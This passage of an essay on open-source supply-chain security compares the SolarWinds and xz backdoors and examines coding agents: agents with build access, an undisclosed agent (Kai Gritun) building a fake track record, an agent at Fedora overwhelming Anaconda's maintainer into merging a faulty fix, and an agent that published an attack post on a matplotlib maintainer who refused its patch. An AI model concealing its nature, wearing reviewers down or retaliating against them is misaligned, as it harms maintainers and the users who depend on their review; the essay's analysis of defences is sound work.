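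WIRED later reported what may well be the first of these. In late May 2020, the US Department of Justice noticed that a server running a trial copy of Orion was communicating with an unfamiliar system on the internet. It called in Mandiant and Microsoft, and the investigators contacted SolarWinds, whose engineers found no vulnerability in their code. The discussions stopped in July with the question unresolved, and in August the department bought Orion. Mandiant installed a tainted copy on its own network on 28 July, around the time it was helping the department.

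Two other security firms came close to finding the backdoor. Volexity traced a break-in at a think tank to an Orion server and suspected a backdoor, but couldn't find one. Palo Alto Networks saw odd activity from its own Orion server in September and contacted SolarWinds, but that didn't uncover the backdoor either.

SC Media asked several security professionals whether the two inquiries were missed chances. Oliver Tavakoli of the security firm Vectra thought that was hindsight, since a large vendor gets hundreds of inquiries and many end without an explanation. Brandon Hoffman of Netenrich, another security firm, thought SolarWinds should have found the backdoor if the activity was related to it. Both spoke two years before WIRED's report. Tavakoli's defence looks weaker given that the Justice Department, Volexity and Palo Alto Networks all traced trouble to Orion within about four months,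 although nobody seems to have known about all three cases at the time.

The engineers may also have been looking for the wrong thing. A vulnerability is a mistake in one's own code, and the repository contained no such mistake. It isn't public whether anyone at SolarWinds examined the file customers were running. Comparing that file with a fresh build from a clean machine might have exposed the difference that summer.

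The Justice Department's inquiry may have warned the attackers, who had access to 71 SolarWinds email accounts. According to Zetter, an FBI official guessed that they removed SUNSPOT in June because they had read about the inquiry. Only the timing supports this. If so, the investigators had the same problem as Red Hat's packagers, whose error reports about xz went to the attacker.

### SolarWinds and xz compared

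| | xz Utils | SolarWinds |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's way in | Useful work and a promotion to maintainer | A break-in, then an employee's account |
| What others relied on | A person | A build system |
| Where the backdoor was | Partly in the repository's test files, partly only in the release archive | Only in the built product |
| Who could read the source | Anyone | The company |
| First clue | Unexplained processor use | An unfamiliar phone on an employee's account |
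| From release to discovery | Just under five weeks | About nine months |
| Known victims | None | About 100 organisations |

SolarWinds and xz needed very different defences. Better vetting of contributors would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because the developers were honest, while a locked-down build system would not have protected xz, because an authorised maintainer made the release. A project that has fixed only one of these weaknesses is still vulnerable to the other attack, and the compromised release will have a valid signature in either case.

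Both attackers were patient. Jia Tan spent more than two years on useful work, and the SolarWinds intruders spent over a year studying the company before they shipped a backdoor. But their resources may have been very different. Jia Tan could have been one person, while Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that his company estimated at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the SolarWinds campaign. That estimate deserves some suspicion, because Microsoft was among the victims and losing to a larger team is less embarrassing.

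The discovery times are weak evidence that open source helps, because luck mattered so much in both cases. Langel's argument that Freund could never have done his investigation on proprietary software needs qualifying, because FireEye did find a backdoor in a proprietary product. But Freund worked more or less alone, while FireEye needed a large team and some very specialised skills, and started investigating only after it was itself broken into. I expect access to the source to help, and these two cases are consistent with that.

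### Agents with access to a build system

A coding agent that can change files on a release build machine is in the position SUNSPOT was in. Even if its pull requests are flawless and a person approved each one, they are no evidence of what it does to the files during a build. This matters for the agents that Ogenrwot and colleagues found inside projects' automation, few of which write code. An agent that only runs tests or sorts bug reports is not low-risk if it shares a machine or credentials with the release build, even though it never submits a change.

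The most direct precaution is to prevent an agent that works on the code from altering the release build or using the signing key. A second build should also run somewhere the agent can't reach. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, told senators more broadly that companies must protect their development platforms at least as well as the rest of their networks.

Giving an agent a temporary environment, as GitHub does with Copilot, is sensible but doesn't rule out a compromise. SolarWinds' virtual machines were also temporary, but the intruders had got into the longer-lived server behind them, so each new machine could start out compromised. Deleting the machines also deleted evidence, and the intruders' tool survived only in a forgotten snapshot. Projects that use agents in their builds should therefore log what each agent runs and store the log where the agent can't edit it.

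Monitoring may be harder with agents than it was at SolarWinds. On an ordinary build server, it is very unusual for a program to edit a source file during a build and then restore it. An agent trying to fix a broken build might do this several times in an afternoon for good reasons, and people will soon ignore an alarm that goes off each time. On a release machine, it is simpler to forbid such edits.

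The agent doesn't have to be malicious for this to happen. The SolarWinds intruders started from an employee's account, and attackers could use an agent's access token the same way if it had the same permissions. An agent that runs tests only needs to read the code and report the results, so its token shouldn't let it publish a release.

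## What does a track record prove when an agent can build one?

A project can limit an agent's access token in a few minutes, but deciding which people deserve more access takes much longer. Open-source projects mostly base that decision on what someone has already contributed. They reason that useful work takes time, so someone who has spent two years of evenings fixing bugs in a compression library probably cares about it, while a thief would have looked for a faster way to make money.

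Economists call this a costly signal. It works as long as the effort is a greater burden for the people a project wants to keep out. An honest volunteer gets something from those evenings, such as a better library or the company of other programmers, while an attacker gets only the access at the end. But the signal never ruled out an attacker who was willing to do all the work, as whoever ran the Jia Tan account was.

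In mid-2024 the company Tidelift asked more than 400 open-source maintainers how the xz attack had affected them. Grams's *In the wake of the xz utils hack* reports that 88% already knew about the attack. Of those, 66% agreed that they now trusted pull requests from outsiders less, or felt they had to vet them more carefully. Only 37% agreed with the same statement about their co-maintainers.

That looks backwards, since Jia Tan had been a maintainer for over a year when the backdoor went in. It is still somewhat reasonable, because most maintainers know their colleagues much better than they know a stranger with a patch. But one respondent gave a reason that is weaker now. This maintainer wrote that the xz attack took longer than people might have expected, but their co-maintainers had put in more time than that, "so I feel confident in their reliability." This is the old argument with a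 longer track record required, and it assumes that building one still takes a person's time.

A track record of good patches still shows that whoever or whatever wrote them can write good patches. But agents remove most of the sacrifice involved in building one, because the work now takes some computing time and very little of the operator's own time. Building a two-year history still takes two years, but one operator can do it with dozens of accounts at once. The Context's *An AI Agent Ran Amok in Fedora* (2026) makes this point about the xz attack.

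Even when an agent can build a track record, maintainers can still rely on a known person who can be held to account. If they have met a contributor, know their employer, or have argued with them for ten years, they have somebody to go back to when something breaks, and that person has a reputation to lose. An agent account provides neither safeguard unless a person takes responsibility for it.

### Kai Gritun's first two weeks

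In September 2025, people still commonly doubted that agents could build a track record at all. In *"AI" alarmism*, a reader's comment on LWN, chris_se (2025) agreed with someone who doubted that a language model could write one solid commit, let alone several months of them. chris_se thought the models of the time were nowhere near capable of a supply-chain attack that depended on such work.

In *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*, Apostol relays the security company Socket's findings about Kai Gritun, an account that appeared on GitHub on 1 February 2026. Within two weeks, the account opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories. Maintainers merged several, including some in the build tool Nx and in a popular set of rules for the JavaScript checker ESLint. The code was good enough to pass human review, and the account answered technical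 questions and revised its work.

Neither the GitHub profile nor the account's commercial website disclosed that Kai Gritun was an AI agent. This became known when the agent identified itself in an email to Nolan Lawson, a maintainer who works at Socket. It had been writing to maintainers to offer paid consulting, citing its merged pull requests as references and accepting cryptocurrency. Apostol says all this happened without human intervention, though somebody presumably set the agent up and expected to receive the money.

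Apostol sees a slight resemblance to xz in Kai Gritun's contributions, but at a much faster pace. The faster pace applies to the easiest stage, getting patches merged. Jia Tan waited just over three months for a first merged commit, fourteen months for commit access and nearly seventeen before building a release. Kai Gritun got patches merged in under two weeks, but nobody has reported that any project offered the account commit access or the right to publish releases. A merged patch gives its author no new permissions, and the next one still has to be reviewed.

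The account also had barely more than one pull request per repository, and no maintainer had dealt with it for long. The emails used the patches as credentials to show strangers. A maintainer of another project who looked up the account would have seen accepted work at well-known projects and might have been a little less cautious. Reputation carried from one project to another is therefore probably easier to fake than reputation inside a project, where the same few people have months to notice that something is wrong.

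### An old account at Fedora

The agent that turned up at Fedora a few months later used an account with a real history. LWN's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) traces the account's activity in Fedora's bug tracker back to at least 2016, and its owner's part in discussions to 2018. He wasn't an especially active contributor, but he was involved in Fedora long before coding agents existed.

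On 27 May 2026 Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance at Fedora, wrote to the account's owner and copied in two of the project's mailing lists. He assumed the owner had set an agent to fix bugs, and called the results "kind of erratic". The account had assigned itself dozens of bug reports, although its owner didn't maintain the packages and so couldn't fix them in Fedora. It had closed some reports as soon as it sent a fix to the original project, before Fedora had that fix. It had dismissed others as not bugs, in several cases with a comment that mostly repeated the reporter's description. In one reply it confidently blamed the firmware and told the reporter to install a driver, which Williamson thought was difficult and could itself cause problems.

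The most serious complaint concerned Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. An agent had sent Anaconda's maintainers an incorrect fix and answered each objection with more generated text, which, Williamson wrote, "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix". The pull request was meant to fix a bug that made installation fail. According to LWN's article, it instead preserved an option that the user had passed to the kernel, which seemed unrelated to the bug. Another developer, Eric Sandeen, looked briefly at the kernel's code and found that the setting was the default anyway, so the patch may have had little effect.

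The change got into a release before anyone raised the alarm. Borisov's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns* reports that Anaconda 45.5 included two of the related pull requests. *The Real Risk Isn't Rogue AI. It's Plausible AI*, a blog post by grith, a company that sells a security tool for agents, gives the release dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | The account changes a bug's severity and priority for no clear reason, the earliest suspicious activity Williamson found |
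| 12 May | It first assigns a bug report to itself |
| 26 May | Anaconda 45.5 comes out with two of the pull requests |
| 27 May | Williamson writes to the mailing lists |
| 28 May | Anaconda's developers report that they have undone the changes in the source code |
| 2 June | Anaconda 45.6 comes out without them |

So the faulty patch was in the newest release for a week. The Context calls 45.5 a stable release, but Anaconda's version numbers follow Fedora's, and Fedora 45 was still in development. The patch probably reached testers but few ordinary users, much like the backdoored versions of xz.

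Later on 27 May the account's owner told Williamson that someone had compromised his credentials and that he hadn't been behind the agent. A further message claimed that he was back in control and gave a GitHub account as his official one. Williamson pointed out that the GitHub account was an hour old and that the recent messages didn't read like the owner's earlier ones. He could think of three explanations: the owner was telling the truth, he had been running the agent all along, or an attacker still controlled his email. Williamson didn't feel qualified to choose between them, and the motive was still unknown when LWN wrote about the case in June. Kevin Fenzi, who runs Fedora's infrastructure, removed the owner's Fedora account from all its groups so it could no longer reassign or close other people's bugs.

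Williamson found nothing that looked outright malicious. Martin Kolman, who works on Anaconda, agreed that this might not have been an attack, but added that an automated attempt at something like xz might look very similar. The replies had been "a bit weird, but still plausible". The Context also finds the choice of targets worrying, because accounts linked to the agent sent changes to a tool that grants administrator privileges on the LXQt desktop and to one that packagers use with openSUSE's build service. An attacker would want to target all of these programs, but an agent working through open bugs in a Linux distribution would also run into such programs fairly often, so the choice is only weak evidence of a plan.

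The Context concludes that checking identity is bound to fail, because the patch came from a legitimate account with ten years of history. But that history belonged to an account on Fedora's bug tracker, and the pull request came from a separate account on GitHub. Kolman recalled that the pull request's author at first looked like a new and eager contributor. The old record seems to have let the agent move bug reports around, while the patch got in through persistence. A project could protect accounts better to keep an agent from borrowing someone's history, but that wouldn't help a maintainer who is too worn out to keep arguing.

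### Asking contributors to disclose AI

When this happened, Fedora already required contributors to disclose the use of an AI tool if a significant part of their work came from it unchanged, according to LWN's *Fedora Council approves AI-assisted contributions policy* (2025). The Linux kernel's documentation asks contributors to credit such tools in an "Assisted-by" line and allows only humans to formally sign off on a patch. In RedMonk's *Somebody is always paying the token bill* (2026), Brian Proffitt of Red Hat describes a more detailed version, in which contributors fill out a form stating whether AI wrote the patch and, if so, what the prompt was. He calls these forms "human speed bumps" and wants them to make the process more transparent without blocking it.

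People disagree about how much AI use contributors should have to disclose. One participant in the debate at LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, argues in *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality* that contributors should flag work that a tool largely generated, but that requiring them to disclose every use would be overkill. Under such a rule, someone who searched the web for a Python question and read the automatic summary above the results would have to declare it.

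A bigger objection is that people with something to hide won't disclose it. Kai Gritun's profile didn't mention AI, and the Fedora agent posted under a person's name. Fedora's policy didn't keep the patch out. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* argues that the policy couldn't apply, because it holds the human contributor responsible and the agent was using a stolen account. That assumes the account owner's explanation is true. If he was running the agent himself, the policy did apply and he ignored it.

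Disclosure rules are more useful with honest people, who are the large majority. Reviewers learn from disclosures where to look harder, and projects can remove someone simply for lying, without having to prove bad intentions. But an honest beginner who discloses may get a slower and less friendly review than a less honest one who doesn't, and people will stop disclosing if projects treat it as an admission of wrongdoing.

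The LLVM contributor's other suggestions would have been more useful to Anaconda's maintainer. They were that contributors should understand and stand behind what they submit, write most of the description themselves, and never paste a reviewer's question into a model and post the answer. A maintainer usually can't prove that someone has broken the last rule, but can close the pull request if two replies in a row fail to address the objection, whether a person or a model wrote them.

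Several people made the same point in Hacker News' *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*, a forum discussion of the case. One was shocked that wearing a maintainer down had worked, because it would get a contributor banned from the projects they knew. Another advised maintainers to let persistent people make their own copy of the project. This is good advice, but Lasse Collin's emails suggest it is hard to follow when a maintainer is tired and feels guilty about being slow.

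### Banning AI, or closing the door

Some projects refuse AI-written code altogether. The Context describes a maintainer who forbids anything made with AI assistance, including the output of AI tools that check or summarise code. He admits that the ban works mainly because it keeps contributions low enough that he has time to talk to each person at length, after which he can usually tell whether they understand their own patch. The screening comes mostly from these conversations, which he could hold without a ban if few enough people contributed.

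A ban has the same weakness as a disclosure rule, since nobody can reliably detect a violation, and it turns away people who would have used the tools carefully and said so. Maintainers can more easily enforce limits on who may contribute, because they don't have to guess whether a patch came from a machine. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) notes that GitHub now lets a repository turn off pull requests, accept them only from collaborators, or cap how many someone without write access may have open at once. A cap would have slowed Kai Gritun very little, though, because the account rarely sent the same project more than one or two pull requests.

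The strictest of these settings accepts pull requests only from collaborators. It would have blocked Jia Tan's first patches, but also those of every other newcomer, and most maintainers started with an unsolicited patch. A respondent to the Tidelift survey saw a need for another layer of vetting but feared that extra friction would scare contributors off: "I cannot afford to be pushing people away." For a project with one tired maintainer, losing a future co-maintainer may be worse than getting a dozen bad patches.

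pkgconf (2026), a project whose tool helps compilers find the libraries a program needs, has gone after the people behind an agent instead. If a person or an agent disrespects the project's autonomy, its maintainers will ban the entire organisation on whose behalf they were acting. This gives companies a reason to supervise their agents, and companies are probably where it will work best. An agent with no known employer leaves the maintainers with nobody to ban except one account, and its operator can open another in minutes.

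### Vouching and identity checks

If the part of a track record that still counts is a known person, projects could ask for that person directly. The oldest way to do this is vouching, where a newcomer gets more access when someone the project already trusts will answer for them. Debian's version requires the two to meet. One commenter on Hacker News wants to revive the web of trust, in which programmers sign each other's cryptographic keys after checking identities face to face. When someone objected that an agent can get a key too, another commenter replied that an agent can't attend a key-signing party.

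The agent's operator can go to such parties, though. The same commenter doubted that many people would be both dedicated enough to do that and stupid enough to let an unsupervised agent act in their name. That is a fair answer to worries about careless hobbyists, but it is much less reassuring about an intelligence service, which could send a pleasant and competent officer to a conference every year and let an agent do the programming. The officer would still take a real risk, because other people would know their face.

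Vouching also passes on mistakes. Collin acted in good faith when he put Jia Tan forward to the Linux developers, and any voucher in his position would probably have done the same. A project can reduce this risk by asking vouchers how they know someone. "We have worked together for two years by email" used to be a strong answer, but an agent can now help produce that kind of history.

One Hacker News commenter would trust anyone whose identity was established before AI agents existed and treat everyone else as suspect. Another replied that Fedora's account would have passed that test. The rule would also become less useful every year, because trusted people would retire and nobody new could join them.

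Protecting existing accounts is less controversial in principle. After the Fedora case, Daniel Berrangé of Red Hat reminded the project that it had last discussed compulsory two-factor login (a code or device as well as a password) following the xz attack. That discussion only led the project to advise its most privileged packagers to turn it on. GitHub has required it since 2023. Others objected that Fedora's login tools handle it badly, that a failed setup could lock people out, and that the bug tracker uses separate accounts which may not support it. Williamson still favoured making it compulsory for the most privileged packagers, partly because the tools would then improve.

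He is probably right, because somebody who takes over a packager's account can send malware almost directly to users. But a second factor only shows that the usual person has logged in. It would have stopped a simple password theft at Fedora, but not an agent that the owner had started himself. The reply from the owner's address included an even weaker check, a made-up word to mark everything he had personally verified. A Hacker News reader got Google's Gemini to end every statement with the same word.

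Checking legal identities would go further, and one commenter even wanted to license programmers. Many contributors would object. People use pseudonyms because they have been harassed, because an employer or a government would disapprove of their work, or because they like to keep hobbies separate. A passport check would exclude many of them, but an attacker with government backing could easily get a passport.

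A legal name also doesn't guarantee accountability. Someone who has used one pseudonym for ten years, answers questions under it and has friends in the project may have much more to lose than a stranger in a distant country with a verified name. For ordinary patches, a project needs neither a legal name nor accountability, as long as someone reads the patches properly. Demanding checks make more sense for the few people who can merge without review or publish releases. A pseudonymous contributor should be able to meet those checks through long acquaintance and the support of someone who knows them well and will vouch for them.

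Charging for each pull request would avoid the question of identity. One commenter proposed a $5 fee that the maintainer could refund. Kai Gritun would have needed $515 up front for two weeks of pull requests, which would probably have discouraged a speculative attempt to sell consulting. Jia Tan's roughly 500 patches would have cost about $2,500, most of it refunded. That is little money for a well-funded attacker, but even $5 is an obstacle for a student in a poor country or anyone without a bank card.

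### Accepting the idea and rewriting the code

Zhang and Sun propose that outside contributors submit a description of their work instead of code for merging. A contributor still works on a change with an agent, and another agent condenses the session into a package that describes the problem, the expected behaviour, the evidence and the approaches that failed. The contributor corrects this package and takes responsibility for it. The project's reviewers then decide whether they want the change. If they do, an agent that the project controls writes the code afresh under the project's own tests and security rules, and people review the result as usual.

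This makes the contributor's record matter less, because the project never has to trust their code. It also makes the project decide early whether the change makes sense. Anaconda's reviewers would have had to ask what a kernel option had to do with a failed installation before looking at a patch. An agent could still have given them plausible evidence, and they might have got tired anyway.

The evidence so far is slight. Zhang and Sun converted seven small pull requests, which real projects had already merged, into packages and scored the results themselves. Six of the seven packages contained enough information to implement the change. When they removed the original code before making the packages, the number fell to five. They also inserted a fake malicious passage into each patch, and all seven packages rejected it, but only because the test setup had labelled it as illegitimate. No maintainers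 took part, and Zhang and Sun present the trial as a check that the format is workable, not as proof that it saves work or keeps attackers out.

Zhang and Sun acknowledge that the extra steps are too much for small fixes and that the project's agent may fail to reproduce what the contributor had in mind. The project, rather than the contributor, would also have to pay for the agent that writes the code. Jason Brooks, Proffitt's colleague at Red Hat, told RedMonk that code may now cost almost nothing to write but someone always pays the token bill. Newcomers also lose out, because the final code is no longer theirs. Zhang and Sun suggest crediting whoever supplied the knowledge separately from whatever wrote the code. That is fair, but a beginner who wants to show that they can program would have a list of accepted proposals instead of code.

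Rewriting the code doesn't help if the idea is the problem. If xz had asked a trusted agent to write Hans Jansen's speed improvement, the agent might well have built the same feature that the backdoor later relied on. The method should work better against files like the ones that hid part of the backdoor, because an outsider's files wouldn't automatically enter the repository. But Jia Tan was no longer an outsider when those files were added, and would have been one of the people running the project's trusted agent.

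## Do coding agents add to maintainers' work or lighten it?

Vetting newcomers, questioning odd patches and rewriting them safely all take maintainers' time, so anything that uses up that time weakens a project's security. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reports that the Ghostty terminal project restricted outside contributions on the grounds that agents had removed the "natural effort-based backpressure" on careless ones. An agent can write a change in minutes, but someone still has to read it, and deciding whether it belongs in the project can take longer than writing it.

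GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. If the number of changes grows faster than the number of reviewers, reviewers must either let changes wait or spend less time on each. Delays are a nuisance, but hurried review makes it easier for someone to plant a backdoor. The maintainers of xz and Anaconda both gave in to pressure.

### What the large studies measured

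Much of the evidence comes from AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by five commercial coding agents. Li and colleagues built it by searching GitHub for traces the agents leave, such as a bot's account name or a line crediting Claude as co-author. It began in mid-2025 with 456,535 pull requests and later grew to 932,791. Several studies, including Duma and colleagues' count of reviews, use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks.

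*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared this subset with 4,027 human pull requests from 810 of the repositories and followed merged changes for 90 days. All 37,623 pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they are weak evidence about the agents people use now. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) has figures up to November 2025 for 489 Python projects. Dividing the counts in each study gives the merge rates below. The newer rates exclude pull requests that were still open, which raises them slightly.

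| Author | Median lines changed | Merged, to July 2025 | Revert within 90 days of merging | Merged, Python projects to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52 | 76% | 11.5% | – |
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 83% | 6.1% | 90% |
| Cursor | 96 | 65% | 11.4% | 54% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 59% | 10.5% | 76% |
| Devin | 61 | 54% | 14.5% | 38% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 43% | 12.5% | 69% |

Projects reverted (undid) Codex's changes about half as often as people's, and Devin's somewhat more often than people's. Revert rates for the other three agents did not differ clearly from the rate for people. For each pull request, Kraishan looked for commits described as reverts in the file it had changed most, so some of those commits may have undone someone else's work.

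Codex's good record needs some caution because it may partly reflect how one project works. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that 22 repositories supplied half of the agents' pull requests in this dataset, and that one of them, Mochi, supplied 8,913. Each of the other agents had fewer than 5,000 across all repositories, so Codex probably wrote much of Mochi's share. In Li and colleagues' smaller selection of projects with over 500 stars, maintainers merged 65% of Codex's pull requests, compared with 77% of people's.

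The agents' code looked slightly safer than people's. Kraishan searched the added lines for security smells, which are patterns that often point to a weakness, such as a password written into the code. Smells appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's (odds ratio 0.63). Claude Code's rate was higher, at 9.5%, but its typical pull request was five to ten times as long as the others, which leaves more room for smells. Per line, every agent was close to the human rate. A pattern search doesn't show whether an attacker could exploit what it finds, and it misses flaws that depend on the surrounding code.

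Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with as many human ones and found that the agents' were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely. By contrast, *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that AI-generated pull requests contained 1.7 times as many issues as human ones, though the report came from CodeRabbit, which sells a review tool. An older laboratory study that Kraishan mentions found vulnerabilities in roughly 40% of Copilot's suggestions, but it tested only situations where security was at stake. An average agent patch in a popular project is probably about as safe as an average human one, but a maintainer who gets five times as many patches still has more work to do.

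Kraishan also found that Copilot's pull requests averaged 3.6 human reviews each. Claude Code's pull requests waited longest for a first human review, plausibly because they were so long. Their median wait was 12.6 hours, compared with one to four hours for the other agents. But the dataset had no review records for human pull requests, and had them for only about 5% of Codex's, so it can't be used to determine whether agents' work needs more review than people's.

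Siddiq and colleagues identified 1,293 pull requests in which an agent was working on security, for example by fixing a vulnerability or changing how users log in. Projects had merged 61.5% of the closed security pull requests, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other closed pull requests. The security ones took a median of 3.9 hours to close, and the others about seven minutes. Siddiq and colleagues attribute this to closer scrutiny, but much of the gap in merge rates probably comes from differences between agents, because Codex had the highest merge rate and rarely worked on security. When each agent's security pull requests are compared with its own other pull requests, the merge rate for security work was 15 percentage points lower for Claude Code, less than 6 points lower for Copilot and Devin, and slightly higher for Cursor and Codex.

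A rejected pull request doesn't always mean the code was bad. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research by Peralta and colleagues in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent.

### Pull requests nobody asked for

Nobody reviews a substantial change carefully in seven minutes. Most likely, developers asked an agent to change their own project, glanced at the result and merged it. Such pull requests take up nobody else's time and probably make up a large part of AIDev. The complaints are mostly about pull requests from strangers.

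Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests marked in their title or label as slop, meaning low-quality AI output. They found 1,786 up to the end of July 2026, in only 76 repositories. Transformers, a library for AI models, and Click, a Python toolkit for command-line programs, together had 42% of them. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, then levelled off. The true total must be higher, since many maintainers close bad pull requests without labelling them.

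Projects merged fewer than 1% of these submissions and closed half of the rest within about six hours. Two-thirds linked to a reported issue, so a link is weak evidence of quality, and only 14% disclosed AI use at the outset. Maintainers gave no reason in 439 cases, and in 117 they said little more than that the submission looked AI-generated. They suspected malicious code in three. Closing poor submissions quickly is a sensible way to cope, but it is little protection against an attacker, who would send a more credible one. It probably also turns away some beginners whose honest work looks AI-generated.

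Afroz and colleagues looked for wider effects in over two million pull requests and issues from 294 widely used projects. They estimated what would have happened in 2025 if earlier trends had continued. Pull requests increased, while the merge rate for people who contribute only once was 18% lower than expected. The method can't separate the effect of AI from other changes that year, and maintainers may have become stricter.

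When companies use AI more, code reviews seem to take longer and to be skipped more often. Treude and Baltes report figures from Faros AI, a developer analytics company, which used data on 22,000 developers to compare each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use. The median time in review rose by 441.5%, and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. Some of the increase in unreviewed merges may not be real, because, as Treude and Baltes point out, some developers now review a change in their conversation with the agent, which leaves no trace on the pull request.

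### Better reports, more work: curl

curl is a tool and library for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, works on it full time and often blogs about the security reports it receives. In *The pressure*, a post from May 2026, he recalled that these posts had begun as complaints about stupid language models and had ended up describing "high quality chaos".

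curl's bug bounty, which began in 2019, paid a little over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Then came a rise in reports from people submitting whatever a language model told them. The share of reports that proved real fell from over 15% to under 5% in 2025, and curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. Even so, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties, but figures from HackerOne, the platform curl used, showed no such rise there.

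The reports changed in March. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that the slop had gone and that the reports were more numerous and better. By May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. His 18 May newsletter, *Daniel's week*, mentions 18 reports in 24 hours, as many as curl once received in two months.

The better reports increased the workload because a real flaw needs a patch, a search for when the mistake got in, and a public advisory, while a nonsense report can be closed once someone has debunked it. Stenberg wrote that his wife had, for the first time, voiced concern about his working hours. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he recalled that vulnerability reports had "sucked all the air out the room" while pull requests queued up. Time spent on accidental flaws therefore left less time for reading new code, where someone might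 plant a deliberate one.

curl's users have gained from all this. In September a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw that could, in rare conditions, have let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. *A UAF turned RCE*, Stenberg's post about it, calls it one of curl's worst in a long time. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026.

### Refusing a patch at matplotlib

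matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, was already facing a "tidal wave" of AI-generated code in early 2026, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. In February Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, closed a pull request from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent published a blog post attacking him by name and accusing him of prejudice.

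In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives two reasons for the refusal. matplotlib requires a human to be involved in every contribution, to limit the burden on its volunteers. He had also set this task aside so that a newcomer could learn from it, even though describing it and measuring the possible speed-up took him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to merge.

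About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to the agent's post. Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations attributed to him that an AI tool had invented, and withdrew the article.

The agent's operator eventually came forward. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the operator had neither ordered the attack nor reviewed it before publication, but left the agent running for six more days. Shambaugh had argued earlier that it wouldn't matter much whether a human had ordered the attack. It would affect who is to blame and how worried people should be about agents doing this unprompted, but the result for a maintainer is much the same, because closing a pull request used to take a minute and can now lead to days of answering accusations. One case can't show how often this will happen, but it does mean that a tired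 maintainer can come under the sort of pressure that xz's did without anyone planning a campaign.

### When agents save work

Agents are most likely to save maintainers work when the maintainers choose the task. Copilot is the clearest example. In Siddiq and colleagues' data, 81% of its security-related pull requests linked to an existing issue, but projects merged only half of them.

Projects merged 54% of the five agents' vulnerability fixes and 66% of their dependency updates. Nobody had to write the merged changes by hand, although someone should have reviewed them, and time spent reviewing the unmerged ones was wasted. Documentation changes were accepted more often. Li and colleagues found that projects merged 89% of Codex's, compared with 77% of people's. Mistakes in documentation rarely break anything, so it's a sensible place for a cautious project to start using agents.

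Some projects already have agents sort incoming reports, but maintainers still do most of the work of rejecting slop. In Raskin and colleagues' data, maintainers closed 90% of the pull requests themselves, and bots closed about 6%. The bots mostly applied simple rules, such as rejecting a pull request that had no proof of testing.

curl volunteered for a more ambitious kind of help in October 2026, when it enrolled in a free service from Anthropic that scans open-source code. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes the first batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed 5 and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right. More often a person had to work through a very long report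 and write the fix, and eleven bugs were still waiting when Stenberg wrote. He was glad of the fixes but thought curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

None of these studies measured how many hours agents save maintainers. Li and colleagues found that Copilot finished half of its pull requests within 13 minutes, but the accepted ones then took a median of 17 hours to get through review. They also cite an experiment in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools. That experiment predates today's agents, so the result may well be different now.

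OpenAI prefers using its own coding agent, Codex, to reviewing outsiders' patches. According to Treude and Baltes, the company accepts no outside code in the Codex repository because implementing a change is "comparatively straightforward with the help of Codex itself".

### Do limits on volume work?

Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 announcements, policies and essays about the future of pull requests, published up to October 2026. The response projects had adopted most often was to restrict who may submit them. Ladybird, a web browser, takes code only from its maintainers. Ghostty automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for. The programming language Rust, which had 1,281 open pull requests, allows AI-written changes only if the contributor discloses the AI and arranges the change beforehand. LLVM bans agents that act without human approval. GitHub added settings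 for restricting and capping pull requests in February and June 2026, according to announcements that Zhang and Sun list.

Those 50 documents contain no measurements of whether any of this improves review. A project that refuses outside code has less to read, but nobody has shown that its maintainers then read the remaining changes more carefully, or how many future maintainers it loses. Afroz and colleagues, who interviewed 11 maintainers and surveyed 229 people in open source, worry about losing future maintainers. They found that communities tend to pick defences that take little effort and protect reviewers for now, but make it hard to stay open.

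curl has tried several measures within a year, which gives at least a rough before-and-after comparison. Reports fell sharply once the bounty ended, though curl had moved to a different reporting platform at the same time. It moved back in March without restoring the payments, and the slop didn't return. Ending the payments may have driven off the worst reporters, or the models may simply have improved. Either way, the total number of reports soon rose to a record.

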